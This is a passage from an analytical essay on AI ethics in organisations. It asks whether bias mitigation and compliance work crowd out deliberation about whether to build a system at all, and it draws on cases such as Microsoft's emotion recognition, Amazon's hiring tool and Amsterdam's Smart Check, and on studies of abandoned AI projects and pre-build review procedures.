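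Face recognition in consumer products is just as unsettled. In June 2026 the magazine WIRED found code for a feature called NameTag in the app for Meta's smart glasses. The feature appeared to be designed to identify people the wearer looked at. *Meta’s smart glasses face-recognition plans may be further along than you realize* (Horne, 2026) reports that the feature was not switched on and that Meta said it was only exploring the technology, although it had added core components as early as January. *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the code was on 50 million phones and that Meta removed it the day after WIRED's discovery. The removal does not commit Meta to abandoning the idea. In New York, Mayor Zohran Mamdani has endorsed a bill to ban face recognition in shops, arenas and other places open to the public, according to the campaign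 group S.T.O.P.

### Microsoft's emotion recognition

From 2015, Microsoft sold software that it said could read emotions such as anger and happiness from photographs of faces. The most influential challenge came from psychologists who doubted that facial expressions reliably reveal feelings. Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues reviewed the evidence at length in 2019. If they were right, the software would still be unreliable even if its errors were balanced between groups.

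On 21 June 2022 Microsoft published a new version of its Responsible AI Standard, the internal rules its product teams must follow, and announced that it would withdraw the emotion features from its Face service rather than try to repair them. New customers lost access at once, and existing customers had a year to stop using them. Natasha Crampton, the company's chief responsible AI officer, cited the lack of scientific agreement on what emotions are, the difficulty of generalising across regions and groups, and privacy concerns. Microsoft also retired features that inferred a person's age and gender.

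This case complicates the crowding-out claim because the standard is itself a compliance document. One of its goals requires a system to be fit for purpose, meaning a valid solution to the problem it is supposed to solve, and a team that applies this goal honestly has to consider whether the product should exist. Still, the software had been on sale for more than six years, and the company had the psychologists' review for nearly three of them.

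The withdrawal was also partial. Microsoft ended general access to the features mainly because the claim behind them was doubtful, but it said they could still be valuable in controlled settings and kept them for Seeing AI, an app that describes the world to blind people. In the same announcement, it kept selling face recognition, which did work, but only to customers who applied for access and had an approved use.

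### Amazon's hiring tool

Amazon's experimental tool for scoring job applicants closely resembles the hiring software in the earlier sections. Jeffrey Dastin of Reuters reported on it in October 2018, relying on five unnamed people familiar with the project. A team in Edinburgh began building the tool, which gave applicants one to five stars, in 2014. The team trained the models on ten years of CVs sent to the company, most of them from men.

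By 2015 Amazon had realised that the software was not rating applicants for technical jobs in a gender-neutral way. The software marked down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and CVs from graduates of two women's colleges. It also favoured verbs more common on men's CVs, such as "executed" and "captured".

Engineers edited the models to treat the offending terms as neutral, but they could not guarantee that the software would not sort applicants unfairly in other ways. The software also often recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs. Amazon disbanded the team by the start of 2017 because executives had lost hope in the project. Dastin's sources said recruiters had looked at the recommendations but had not relied on them alone. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates.

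Dastin's account suggests that Amazon abandoned the tool because mitigation had failed, the results were poor, and managers no longer thought it was worth having. This is a more modest story than the one people often tell, in which a company discovers bias and does the right thing. Nothing in the account suggests that anyone asked whether resemblance to past applicants should decide who gets a job. Amazon had also formed a new team in Edinburgh to try automated screening again, this time with a focus on diversity.

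### Which claim the cases support

| System | Who questioned its existence | Mitigation and its result | Outcome | Claim supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smart Check | Participation Council, 2022 | Reweighting evened out errors by nationality until the pilot | City stopped it in 2023–24 | Both |
| Face recognition | Hassein, 2017 | Errors on darker-skinned women fell sharply | Three companies held back in 2020; police use is growing in Britain | Both |
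| Emotion recognition | Psychologists, 2019 | None that could repair the basic fault | Microsoft withdrew general access in 2022 | Coexistence |
| Amazon's hiring tool | Nobody on record | Edits to the models did not make them reliable | Amazon disbanded the team by 2017, then tried again | Coexistence, weakly |

Bias testing gave the alderman his reason to stop Smart Check, which supports the coexistence claim. Earlier, however, a good test result had let the project continue despite objections that the test did not address. This is the clearest evidence of crowding out in the four cases, but it is not proof, because an administration that wanted to save €2.4 million a year might have overridden the Participation Council without any fairness tests.

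Companies still refused to sell face recognition to the police after an audit led to repairs. Britain's plans fit the crowding-out claim better, since the government is introducing new safeguards alongside more face recognition vans. But it calls the technology the biggest breakthrough in catching criminals since DNA matching, and would probably want the vans even without the safeguards.

Microsoft's withdrawal is the best evidence that a compliance process can lead a company to give up a product. Amazon's case shows only that a company can end a project after failing to fix it, since its managers apparently never debated the tool's purpose.

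## The argument that mitigation and deliberation can coexist

Taken literally, the claim that mitigation and deliberation can coexist needs only one example, and Microsoft's withdrawal of emotion recognition is probably one. Critics can accept this and still argue that mitigation and compliance work tends to crowd out deliberation.

People who defend mitigation usually claim more than that it can coexist with deliberation, but their arguments differ. Some think mitigation produces the evidence for stopping a project. Some care more about the people whom existing systems already hurt, and some think legislatures should decide what companies may build. Others point out that rules can forbid a product outright, or that design work gives a team chances to talk about values. An objection to one of these arguments often doesn't apply to the others.

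### Evidence for stopping

Whether to abandon a system should depend partly on what it does, and the people who test and repair it often know this best. An organisation that did no mitigation would have less evidence for the decision. Amsterdam's alderman relied on the pilot's biased results when he ended Smart Check, and the Gender Shades audit probably helped keep police use of face recognition in dispute.

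A company can learn more from a failed attempt to fix a system than from an audit. An audit could have shown Amazon that its hiring tool was biased, but its engineers had to try fixing the tool before the company learned that it could not guarantee a fix.

The value of such information depends on what the organisation is prepared to do with it. Suppose the hiring firm sees a 70 per cent chance that the scoring software is sound and would save it €200,000, and a 30 per cent chance that the software has a bias nobody can remove, which would cost it €400,000 in lawsuits and bad hires. Buying without a test is worth €20,000 on average (0.7 × 200,000 − 0.3 × 400,000). With a perfectly reliable test, the firm could buy only sound software, and the average would rise to €140,000. The test is therefore worth up to €120,000, but only because the firm would decide not to buy biased software. If it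 will use the software whatever the test shows, the test adds nothing to this decision, though it may still help with repairs.

Critics answer that tests measure only some of what matters. Amsterdam could not have learned from an error rate whether it had the right to profile applicants. *Ethics as a service* (Morley, Elhalal and colleagues, 2021) describes further gaps in auditing. Outside auditors typically examine parts of a system rather than its overall function. They often arrive after launch, when the system may already have harmed people, and they may lack the access or expertise they need. A company's own auditors have better access but face conflicts of interest.

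This argument works well for systems that perform badly, but it is much less helpful for a system that performs well and should still not exist. A good audit may even make such a system harder to stop.

### People whom systems already hurt

A court or welfare office may keep using a flawed system for years despite criticism. In the earlier welfare example, raising the threshold for group B spares 360 people a needless investigation. Someone who wants the office to stop scoring applicants, but expects it to continue, has no obvious reason to oppose the change. Refusing to help would leave the tool in place and those people worse off.

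Critics reply that the repair may keep the tool in use. Suppose the office has 10,000 such applicants every year, and public anger would have ended the original tool after two years. By then it would have sent investigators to 2,580 people with correct claims. The repaired tool sends them to 930 such people a year. If the repair calms the anger and the tool stays in use for more than about two years and nine months, more people will face a needless investigation than if nobody had repaired it.

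Ben Green, whose article in *Technology Ethics in Action* (2021) calls for an openly political approach to data science in place of an ethical one, borrows a useful distinction for such cases from the philosopher André Gorz. A *reformist reform* tries to make an existing system work better on its own terms, which tends to entrench it. A *non-reformist reform* starts from what people need and changes who has power over them, even if the present system cannot easily accommodate the change. This kind of reform can weaken the system.

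Moving the threshold is a reformist reform. The office keeps its score, makes fewer mistakes and has a better answer for the next councillor who complains. If the office instead let applicants refuse to be scored, or had to win a new vote every year to keep the tool, applicants or their representatives would gain some power over it. Both changes could also reduce harm, so a critic who uses Green's distinction does not have to oppose mitigation in general, but does have to ask how a particular repair will affect the chances of ending the system later.

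That is often impossible to know in advance. Gender Shades, for example, led to better products and helped campaigners against police use of facial recognition. The calculation about the welfare office also leaves out whatever would replace the tool. If caseworkers took over and investigated just as many innocent people, ending the tool early would gain nothing.

Campaigners who block a repair because a harmful tool is easier to abolish also face a moral objection. They are using the hardship of the people the tool wrongly flags in the meantime as a means to an end. Those people haven't agreed to this, and campaigners ought at least to ask them first. The harm-reduction argument seems strongest where abolition is unlikely and the repair doesn't require new contracts or data that would make the system harder to remove.

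### Who should decide

Some defenders of mitigation think engineers should not decide what society may have, because nobody elected them and their moral views may be no better than anyone else's. They think legislatures and the public should decide what companies may build, and a company's staff should then make the permitted products as safe and fair as they can.

A chief officer at a large business software company used a similar argument in a case that Wong (2025) recounts in *Towards Creating Infrastructures for Values and Ethics Work*. Francine, who worked on user experience there, learned with some colleagues that a client had a part in harming migrant families trying to cross borders and wanted help with its software. They drafted a letter explaining that the work violated their personal values. By Francine's account, the officer told them, in effect, "do your job", and argued that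 if they could refuse, anyone might stop work over personal values. The company hired an outside contractor to help the client.

The manager had a point. A large company cannot easily let each employee choose its customers, and the next employee to object might refuse to work for a mosque or an abortion clinic. But the executives who decided to serve this client had no public mandate either. The law usually lets a company refuse a customer as well as accept one, so somebody at the company was making a moral choice in any case.

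Legislatures also take time. *Regulating for ethical culture* (Treviño, Haidt and Filabi, 2017), a review of research on ethics in organisations, notes that much of the unethical behaviour found at work is not covered by law, and that the law has not yet caught up with other matters, such as whether people use new information technology ethically. Leaving the decision to the legislature means that the company builds the product in the meantime.

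This argument also gives the coexistence claim less support than it first appears to. On this view, ethics staff in companies ask only how to build things, as the critics say, and are right to do so. That would be reassuring if somebody else reliably asked whether to build them. In Amsterdam, city staff worked on the model for more than three years before the elected councillors heard about it. If engineers are to leave such decisions to elected representatives, they need to notice when there is a decision to make and tell those representatives in time.

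### Rules that forbid a product

Compliance can lead a team to ask whether it should build a product at all, because some rules are bans. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act forbids social scoring, so a team that checks its product against the article may have to drop the product. A ban also helps ethics staff make their case, since regulation was one of the few arguments that worked for the people Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed.

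Critics can answer that a list of banned products encourages people to regard everything else as approved. A manager who might once have wondered whether a doubtful product was acceptable stops wondering when the legal department confirms that it is not on the list. It is unclear how often this happens, but the day-care fines in Haifa give the worry some support.

A company can guard against this by putting an open question next to the list, as Microsoft does with its fitness-for-purpose goal. But open questions are harder to audit than lists, and the answer depends more on who gives it and what that person has to gain.

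### Conversations that start during design

Katie Shilton, who studies ethics and technology design at the University of Maryland, took part in two engineering projects to observe them. In one, a laboratory wrote software that used mobile phones to track people's locations, habits and behaviour. In the other, engineers designed a future internet architecture. MITH's *Finding Values Levers*, a summary of a talk by Shilton, reports that technical work in both projects raised ethical problems, such as how to avoid surveillance and encourage equity.

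Shilton found that certain activities helped engineers agree that social values mattered to the design. She calls these *values levers*, "practices that open new conversations about social values" and encourage a team to adopt those values as design criteria. For example, an engineer who tries the tracking software on herself might see on a map that it has recorded her visit to a clinic. She would then have a reason to bring up privacy at the next meeting, and her colleagues could discuss it as a practical matter, such as how soon the software should delete a location.

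Erik Fisher, a scholar of science policy, started such conversations on purpose. He spent long periods in an engineering laboratory and regularly asked the researchers what they were deciding, what they were taking into account, what else they could do and what might result. Other social scientists and humanities scholars later used the method in laboratories in several countries. The researchers they questioned sometimes changed their work as a result, for example by adopting safer practices.

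These studies are good evidence against one version of the crowding-out claim, that technical work necessarily drives out talk about values. Technical work can also give people something definite to talk about. For example, someone who finds "respect for autonomy" too vague to discuss may have firm views about a map of her own movements.

Critics can reply that most of this talk concerns how to build a product, not whether to build it. A values lever succeeds, in Shilton's sense, when the team agrees on design criteria, so a decision not to build the product would not count as a success. Fisher calls his approach "midstream modulation" because it takes place after research is authorised and before its results are adopted. He works at that stage because researchers then have some freedom in how they carry out a project. The questions could lead a researcher to give up the project, but the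 method is not designed for that purpose.

Wong adds that tools for ethical design tend to be designed as if their users have the power to act on what they find, and Francine did not have that power. Wong would therefore put more effort into law and policy, and into changing how companies make decisions, including their internal reviews.

Who takes part in the conversation may also matter. Shilton and Anderson (2017), in *Blended, Not Bossy*, consider four arrangements: people affected by a design can represent their own values, a specialist can lead the discussion, the team can make such discussions routine, or it can rely on members who set a moral example. The first seems most likely to raise the question of whether to build at all, since people outside the team don't depend on the product for their jobs. Amsterdam's Participation Council raised it almost at once, although the city was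 free to ignore the answer.

### What surveys of ethics programmes found

Large companies had compliance programmes long before they had AI ethics teams. In 1991 the US Sentencing Commission published guidelines that allowed lighter penalties for companies with an effective programme for preventing and detecting crime. According to Treviño, Haidt and Filabi, most large companies have set one up since then. Researchers have therefore had time to study whether such programmes weaken employees' own sense of right and wrong.

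Weaver (2014), in *Encouraging ethics in organizations*, describes two approaches that a single ethics programme can combine. A *compliance orientation* relies on rules, monitoring and punishment, while a *values orientation* tries to get employees to see the company's values as their own. One company that took the second approach closed its executive dining rooms, which helped to show that its talk of mutual respect applied to everyone.

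The best-known survey, reported in *Managing ethics and legal compliance* (Treviño, Weaver and colleagues, 1999), covered employees at six large American companies. *How Your Ethics Programs Are Perceived* (1999), a magazine report on what appears to be the same survey, gives the number of employees as more than 2,800. The values-based approach worked best. Effective programmes were associated with less unethical behaviour, greater awareness of ethical issues and more willingness to bring managers bad news. The most damaging factor was employees' belief that the programme existed only to protect top managers from blame. The magazine report adds that a programme seen this way could lead to more misconduct than having no programme.

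The survey also covered nine features of company culture, such as fair treatment of employees and open discussion of ethical issues. Killingsworth (2012), in *Modeling the Message*, reports that each had a significant positive effect on all seven outcomes studied, and that culture had a greater effect than the type of programme.

*Compliance and Values Oriented Ethics Programs* (1999) looked more closely at a single large financial services company. Employees' perception of a values orientation was linked to seven outcomes, and their perception of a compliance orientation to four of the same seven. For one outcome, the willingness to report misconduct, the effect of one orientation depended on the other. Looking back on this research, Weaver concludes that the two are "not mutually exclusive, up to a point". A company that cares about respect may have to dismiss a bully, and employees who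 share its values may take its rules more seriously.

Weaver reports that both orientations have good effects, though those of compliance are smaller. If compliance generally drove out ethical concern, employees who saw a lot of it should have been less alert to ethical problems or less willing to speak up. This does not contradict Tenbrunsel and Messick's experiments, because their participants faced a weak penalty in isolation, while employees encounter rules alongside everything else they know about their employer.

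The surveys offer product teams less reassurance than they seem to. They record employees' opinions, so people who liked their employer may have praised both its programme and their colleagues' conduct. Most of the research also doesn't address whether a product should exist. Treviño, Haidt and Filabi note that studies in this field typically examine breaches of accepted norms, such as lying, cheating and stealing. A clerk at Logan-Nolan might readily report a colleague for padding his expenses without ever thinking about the drones. The most relevant outcome is probably employees' willingness to bring managers bad news, which would include the view that a product should not exist.

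### Ethics washing and ethics bashing

The legal scholar Elettra Bietti argues that some critics of ethics washing go too far by equating ethics with the boards, codes and voluntary schemes that companies have set up, and dismissing it along with them. She calls this "ethics bashing". In her view, moral philosophy is a way of inquiring into what people should do, and it does not commit anyone to preferring ethics boards or self-regulation over law or political organising. It can be used to question all of these, as well as the companies that pay for ethics boards.

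She is right that critics need ethics themselves, since anyone who calls an ethics board a sham is relying on some idea of what a real one would do. But many critics object to ethics as a job in companies, which her defence of ethics as a kind of inquiry doesn't address. Green, who introduces the collection in which her article appears, draws almost the same distinction between ethics as inquiry and ethics as companies practise it, but he still warns that current approaches enable ethics washing.

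Morley and colleagues try to make ethical inquiry part of developers' work. They worry that developers treat an ethics tool as a test to pass once and forget, which can give them a false sense of security. They instead propose a continuing process with three stages. *Validation* is about whether developers are building the right system, *verification* about whether they are building it in the right way, and *evaluation* about whether it still works as it should after launch.

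An independent board and the company would share the work. The board would write a code of principles with the people the company's products may affect, approve a list of tools and audit the company's conduct as a whole. Employees would work out what the principles mean for their own product, choose tools from the list and publish their reasons. This arrangement is modelled on a type of cloud computing in which a provider supplies the basic infrastructure and customers build their own software on it. The process must also include a way to shut down a system that breaches the principles.

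This is probably the most detailed answer to the fear that compliance replaces thought, and the power to close a system down gives it real authority. It has two weak points. Validation comes close to asking whether to build, but a team looking for "the right system" may never consider building none. Morley and colleagues also hold that a system can be fairer than another but never simply fair or unfair, which makes it hard to say when one has breached a principle of fairness. An agreed threshold could address this second problem. They compare fairness to speed, and a town can set a speed limit without deciding what counts as fast in absolute terms. But somebody has to set the threshold for fairness, preferably before the system is built.

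They acknowledge that nobody yet knew whether the scheme would work. Digital Catapult, a British organisation that supports technology start-ups, was trying out part of it, and five of the six authors had ties to that organisation.

### Is "responsible use" a tenable position?

Bietti's article sets out a middle ground between ethics washing and ethics bashing. Bender and Muldowney (2026), in *Six Problems With Talking About the “Ethical” or “Responsible” Use of “AI”*, think a similar middle ground is untenable. They criticise people who recognise the harms of products sold as AI but leave room for using them responsibly.

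Much of the essay describes how such people argue. Some take criticism of the technology as criticism of themselves, and others answer a complaint about data centres by asking whether the critic flies or eats meat. These are poor responses, but a person could believe in responsible use without making them.

Bender and Muldowney have a better answer to those who appeal to unmet needs. People do lack health advice and good schools, and a chatbot can look like a solution, but that doesn't show that it meets those needs or is worth the harm it does to other people. This is a fair challenge to the harm-reduction argument, whose proponents can go from "people are suffering" to "so we should improve the product" without considering other kinds of help.

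They call the position untenable mainly because it requires people to defend companies that behave badly. This objection is about complicity, and it would remain even if every company deliberated carefully about each product. Its strength depends on the case. A newspaper that pays for a chatbot and publicly praises it supports the company behind it, but an auditor who publishes the chatbot's failures hardly does. Neither does an engineer who repairs a welfare tool that the city built itself.

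Bender and Muldowney also recommend that people stop treating everything sold as AI as one thing. Software that turns scanned pages into text has been useful to journalists for years, and people can accept it without defending chatbots. For any tool, they suggest asking what need it would meet, what evidence there is that it works and how else that need could be met. Someone who asks these questions honestly is deliberating, and some tools will pass. They clearly expect chatbots to do badly, but their method is closer to case-by-case judgement than their title suggests.

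### What organisations usually do

Examples show that mitigation and deliberation can coexist, but they are weak evidence of how often this happens. Ethical Systems' *Compliance & Ethics Programs* observes that companies generally focus much more on compliance than on ethics. It lists as an open question whether too much emphasis on compliance crowds out ethics.

Weaver suggests that compliance gets the attention because businesses, courts and politicians all need to show others that they are doing their jobs, and a written policy or a count of investigations is relatively easy to show. An honest discussion that ends with a product being dropped leaves less to show. This pressure would favour compliance even if compliance did nothing to discourage deliberation, so the greater attention to compliance does not by itself prove the critics right.

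Outsiders also cannot settle the matter by asking executives. Treviño, Haidt and Filabi report that senior managers almost certainly see their company's ethical culture as rosier than ordinary employees do, partly because bad news does not reliably reach them. They recommend that an independent body run anonymous surveys of staff at all levels. Such a survey could include questions about whether employees know of a proposal that their company dropped on ethical grounds, whether they have ever thought one should be dropped, and whom they told.

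## How organisations decide not to build

A single case, such as Microsoft's withdrawal of emotion recognition, cannot show why organisations usually end projects. Some researchers have therefore collected examples of stopped projects, and others have designed procedures to help teams consider whether to build something before they start.

### Why projects stop

*To Build or Not to Build?*, by Shreya Chappidi and Jatinder Singh, reviews about 160 papers, news stories and industry reports and sorts the reasons for stopping into six groups. It then looks for these reasons in two sets of real cases.

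One set came from the AIAAIC Repository, a crowdsourced public database of AI incidents and controversies. Chappidi and Singh searched its 2,109 entries for words such as "suspension" and "withdrawal" in the field that records how the organisation responded. After they removed cases that didn't fit, such as those where the organisation had only updated the system, 91 abandoned systems remained, about 4 per cent of the database. Organisations stopped 77 of them (85 per cent) after deployment and about 5 per cent at the proposal stage.

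The other set came from a survey of people who commission, design, build or monitor AI systems. The 28 usable responses described 12 abandoned projects, 23 projects that respondents thought were justified, and five that continued although respondents thought the organisation should have stopped them.

| Reason | Example | Database: 91 abandoned | Survey: 12 abandoned | Survey: 5 wrongly continued |
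|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical concerns | Discrimination or loss of privacy | 81 | 3 | 0 |
| Feedback from stakeholders | Protests by users or employees | 45–48 | 6 | 2 |
| Legal concerns | Data protection law | 37–38 | 1 | 0 |
| Problems in development | Nothing in the data measures what the system should predict | 23–26 | 11 | 3 |
| Lack of resources | Too little computing power or expertise | 4 | 6 | 3 |
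| Organisational dynamics | No senior manager backs the project | 3–10 | 8 | 1 |

A project can have several reasons. The ranges appear where the paper's text and its summary table give different counts.

Ethical concerns played a part in 89 per cent of the database cases but only a quarter of the abandoned projects in the survey. Much of this gap probably comes from how Chappidi and Singh found the cases. A system usually enters the database because someone noticed harm or controversy, which seldom happens before launch. Protests and lawsuits are also easier for outsiders to see than budget problems.

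Suppose a group of companies stops 100 projects, 90 before launch and 10 after, and that 9 in each group are stopped for ethical reasons. A database that included only the projects stopped after launch would show ethical reasons behind 90 per cent of them, while the true figure for all stopped projects is 18 per cent.

The survey has its own biases. Chappidi and Singh recruited volunteers through LinkedIn, Slack, mailing lists and workshops, and the volunteers were more willing to describe projects that continued than projects that stopped. They may not have known why their managers lost interest, or may have remembered a moral objection as a technical one. Twelve projects are also too few for reliable percentages. Still, the survey covers early decisions that the database mostly misses, since only one of the 12 projects, a chatbot for people applying for public assistance, had reached deployment.

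All three surveyed projects with ethical problems also had development problems, so the survey has no clear case of a team stopping for ethical reasons alone. It also has no case of a company overriding an ethical objection, because respondents gave other reasons for wanting to stop the five projects that continued. In one of these five, the respondent had warned that software for extracting details from leases might make things up, but the client "favored an AI-integrated solution first".

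A technical reason for stopping can still partly answer whether a system should be built, as when a team finds that nothing in its data measures what it wants to predict. Other reasons leave that question open. Three respondents said it was cheaper or easier to outsource the work, so their organisations gave up building a system but not necessarily using one. Many respondents expected their organisation to return to the project, for instance when it had "more time". Most reported no set procedure for deciding whether to go ahead.

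Governments also often stop projects because the systems don't work well enough. *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) identified 61 automated systems that public bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused or cancelled. Officials' doubts about effectiveness contributed to 31 of these decisions, more than any other factor. Criticism or protest from civil society contributed to 26, critical media investigations to 24 and legal action to 19. Officials' own concerns about privacy, fairness or discrimination contributed to 13.

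Of the 61 systems, agencies stopped 31 after putting them into use, nine after a pilot and only three during development. The other 18 cases were pre-emptive bans or moratoriums, many of them on face recognition. Those who refused early were therefore mostly rejecting a whole type of system rather than a particular proposal. But Redden and colleagues found their cases through experts, news reports and public documents, so they too probably missed many proposals that officials dropped quietly.

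### How campaigns stop a system

Many systems in these collections stopped only after outsiders objected. Johnson, Moharana and colleagues (2024), in *The Fall of an Algorithm*, studied 40 algorithms that people had campaigned against, of which 24 had been abandoned in at least one place and 16 were still in use. They divide a campaign into six phases, which can overlap, repeat or be missing:

1. **Discovery.** People learn that the algorithm exists or does harm. Pittsburgh tried out predictive policing for more than a year before a public report revealed it.
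2. **Diagnosis.** Critics gather evidence. In Missouri, legal aid organisations and researchers worked with home care nurses to estimate how a proposed formula for allocating care would affect 1,200 patients.
3. **Dissemination.** Critics take their concerns to the press, politicians or the street. Oregon ended a four-year pilot of its child neglect tool two weeks after an Associated Press story.
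4. **Dialogue.** The organisation answers its critics or tries to discredit them. An official of the American eating disorder charity NEDA accused a woman of lying about harmful advice from its chatbot, then retracted the accusation.
5. **Decision.** The organisation repairs the algorithm, leaves it alone or gives it up, or a court or legislature ends its use.
6. **Death.** The organisation winds the algorithm down, and people seek redress for what it did to them.

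Critics can get a decision reversed, but the process can be slow and expensive. It took three years to end an Arkansas algorithm that had cut disabled people's hours of home care. In a similar case in Idaho, lawyers for the people affected spent 2,000 hours, and more than $40,000 on experts, to reach a settlement. Even after a reversal, most organisations did not reconsider the decisions their algorithms had already made.

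Companies dropped consumer products faster than governments dropped systems used on people who might not know about them. Stand-alone products such as chatbots were also easier to drop than algorithms that other work depended on. When courts ruled against algorithms that assessed people's eligibility for care, officials had to find another way to assess them quickly.

Many organisations tried to repair an algorithm before they abandoned it. The failed repair may have shown them that they had to stop, or the attempt may have delayed a decision they could have made earlier. We cannot determine which from the timelines alone, so the pattern fits both sides of the dispute.

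Johnson and colleagues included algorithms that survived, so they could compare them with the abandoned ones. But they chose cases with plenty of public documentation, so the 24 abandoned algorithms do not show that 60 per cent of campaigns succeed. They also suspect that organisations had reasons they did not publish, such as financial forecasts or pressure from shareholders. When one organisation gives up an algorithm, its maker can still sell it to others. A month after the Los Angeles police dropped the predictive policing software PredPol, the company behind it changed its name to Geolitica.

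### A guidebook for public agencies

Public agencies could avoid some of these campaigns by asking whether to build a system before they start. In *The Situate AI Guidebook*, Kawakami, Coston and colleagues (2024) designed a procedure for this over eight months with 32 people from four American public agencies and three community groups. The participants included agency leaders, AI developers, frontline workers and community advocates.

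The guidebook contains 132 questions: 52 about the system's goals and intended use, 38 about society and law, 18 about data and models, and 24 about how the agency would run the system. An agency would use it in four stages:

1. A facilitator picks the topics and invites the people who should discuss them. Questions about data might need only developers, while questions about society also need frontline workers and legal experts.
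2. The group discusses a selection of the questions. The facilitator records disagreements and anything the group cannot yet answer.
3. The facilitator writes a report that gives a recommendation, the reasons for it, the remaining tasks and the main arguments against it.
4. The agency publishes the report, invites comments from the public and says how it will respond.

For one question, participants imagine that the tool improves its target perfectly, then say what problems it might create elsewhere. They cannot answer by proposing better accuracy, because the question already assumes that the tool works. Another question is what evidence suggests that the problem exists. One developer recalled that managers had wanted a model to find fraud where nobody suspected any. The developer thought the model would produce more referrals than investigators could handle.

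The guidebook mostly avoids yes-or-no questions because its designers did not want the discussion to become a compliance exercise. They cite Madaio and colleagues' research on fairness checklists for the idea that a tool should prompt discussions that might not otherwise happen. A checklist used this way can get an engineer to raise an objection, but it does not give the engineer any power to act on it.

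The guidebook has the same limit, because the group only makes a recommendation. An early version required everyone to agree before the project could move forward, so a single frontline worker could have held it up. Kawakami and colleagues dropped this requirement after participants called it impractical. Now the agency can go ahead despite objections, although it has to record the main ones in the report.

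The people a system would affect also play little part in the current version. The workshops are for agency staff, and the public comments only after the group has made its recommendation. Even frontline workers may find it hard to speak in front of their managers. One suggested that they first meet separately and write down their concerns.

When its designers published the guidebook, nobody had measured whether it changes decisions, though the four agencies planned to try it. It would be useful to know how many proposals the agencies dropped, and whether they would have dropped the same ones without the guidebook.

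### Choosing between ideas

An organisation can also compare several ideas before it commits to one. In *Making the Right Thing*, Jung, Saxena and colleagues (2025) tried this with 15 designers, engineers, data scientists and business specialists in four teams. In 90-minute online workshops, the teams pretended to work for an education company and judged six ideas for AI products.

Each idea came on a card that described what the system would do, what data it would need, who would pay for it, who would use it and who else it would affect. Participants first rated the idea individually by answering 15 questions about whether people would want it and whether the company could build and afford it. Some of these questions covered bias, misuse and harm to society. Each participant then marked the idea as a "keeper", a "maybe" or a "showstopper". Finally, the team discussed its disagreements and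 placed the idea on a chart of risks and benefits.

All four teams put the same two ideas in the corner for high risk and low benefit. One would have used classroom cameras, test scores and student evaluations to grade teachers. The other would have watched students' faces and eye movements for signs of cheating. The teams expected the first system to be useful to school administrators, but decided that the risks to teachers mattered more. This is a good sign, because a company could easily have ignored the teachers, who would neither buy nor use the system.

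The agreement is less impressive because the researchers had chosen the six ideas to cover a range of risks and benefits. Nobody in the workshops stood to lose a bonus or a customer by rejecting an idea. No comparison group judged the same ideas without the cards and charts, so the study cannot show that the method improved anyone's judgement.

Participants often wanted to improve an idea instead of rejecting it. When they discussed software for marking essays, one proposed selling it as an exam preparation tool and another proposed turning it into an assistant for teachers. These may be better products, but the discussion had moved from whether to build the software to how to build it, even though the exercise was designed for choosing between ideas.

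Participants' accounts of their real jobs are more discouraging. Most had no part in deciding which new products their organisation would make. The few who did said that board members or investors often overrode the final choice in favour of ambitious, risky ideas that followed market trends. According to Jung and colleagues, staff in all four workshops described similar frustration with their leaders. A company run this way could adopt the method and still build whatever its investors wanted.

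### Microsoft's review of sensitive uses

Microsoft already uses a review procedure for its own products. In its entry for the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, the company defines a sensitive use as one that could have a significant impact on people or society, for example on life opportunities, physical safety or human rights. Product teams must report any such use to the company's Office of Responsible AI and take additional steps. The office also defines restricted uses, which have specific limits on development or deployment.

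Hiring software would probably count as a sensitive use, because it affects who gets a job. The definition therefore covers some systems that work well and break no law. But the duty to notify the office about a project does not establish who can stop it.

The review can apparently end in refusal. Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech* reports that Microsoft says it has declined to build and deploy certain applications. Judging how often this happens would require separate counts of reviews, refusals and conditional approvals.

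One Microsoft case study describes how a team used the review to develop and deploy a memory feature with high standards of privacy and security. This is evidence that the review can improve a product, but we can learn little from it about whether the review can stop one.

The timing of reviews also matters. Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) covers the programme in its chapter on releasing generative AI. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* describes a central check before release to verify that teams have "appropriately addressed" the risks, which mostly concerns how to build a product rather than whether to build it. Some reviews may begin much earlier, and the process may have changed since older accounts. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *Microsoft expands AI oversight in 2026 transparency report* that the company has reworked its Responsible AI Standard.

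| Procedure | Who asks, and when | Criteria | Who can refuse | Evidence of an effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Situate AI Guidebook | Agency staff, before development or adoption | 132 mostly open questions | The agency, after a recommendation from the group | Not measured at publication |
| Concept selection | A mixed product team, before choosing what to build | 15 ratings of value, feasibility, cost and harm | The team in the exercise, but often senior managers or investors in practice | Four teams rejected the same two invented products |
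| Microsoft's sensitive-use review | Product teams and a central office, before release | Possible effects on opportunities, safety or rights | Microsoft | The company says it has declined some applications |

### When refusal is a real option

These cases suggest that an organisation is really deciding whether to build a system if it asks the question early, gives someone the authority to refuse, writes down its criteria and keeps a record of refusals. None of the studies compares organisations that meet these conditions with those that don't, so this inference is untested.

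The value of asking early whether to build is the easiest to support. Johnson and colleagues found that organisations that announced an algorithm before using it, as Missouri did, sometimes dropped it before it could do harm. Two teams in Chappidi and Singh's survey struggled to establish correct answers to train or test their models against, but they stopped only when they were retraining or evaluating the model. Stopping at the start for that reason might have saved them months. But asking early is not enough, as Amsterdam carried on with Smart Check even though its Participation Council had objected before the pilot.

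The authority to refuse therefore matters at least as much. Someone must be able to say no without a more senior person quietly reversing the decision, and preferably without losing money for it. NIST's go/no-go decision doesn't guarantee this, because the organisation chooses who makes it. Refusal also has to be practical. An agency that has dismissed its application assessors will find it hard to switch off the software that replaced them, so it needs a fallback plan before the project starts.

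Written criteria are harder to change once a team has become attached to its project. A public agency could decide in advance not to build a tool if nobody can check its predictions, or if the tool would make a decision that people are entitled to have a human make.

The guidebook's open questions encourage thought but don't require a manager to stop. An organisation probably needs a few firm reasons for refusing to build a product, and open discussion of everything else.

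A record of refusals would let auditors check whether anyone uses the authority to refuse. It should include the proposal, the reason for refusing it and what would have to change before anyone could propose it again. Chappidi and Singh recommend that organisations set out such conditions for returning to an abandoned project. Better data would be a reason to reconsider a hiring tool that a company refused for lack of data, but not one it refused because applicants deserve a human reader.

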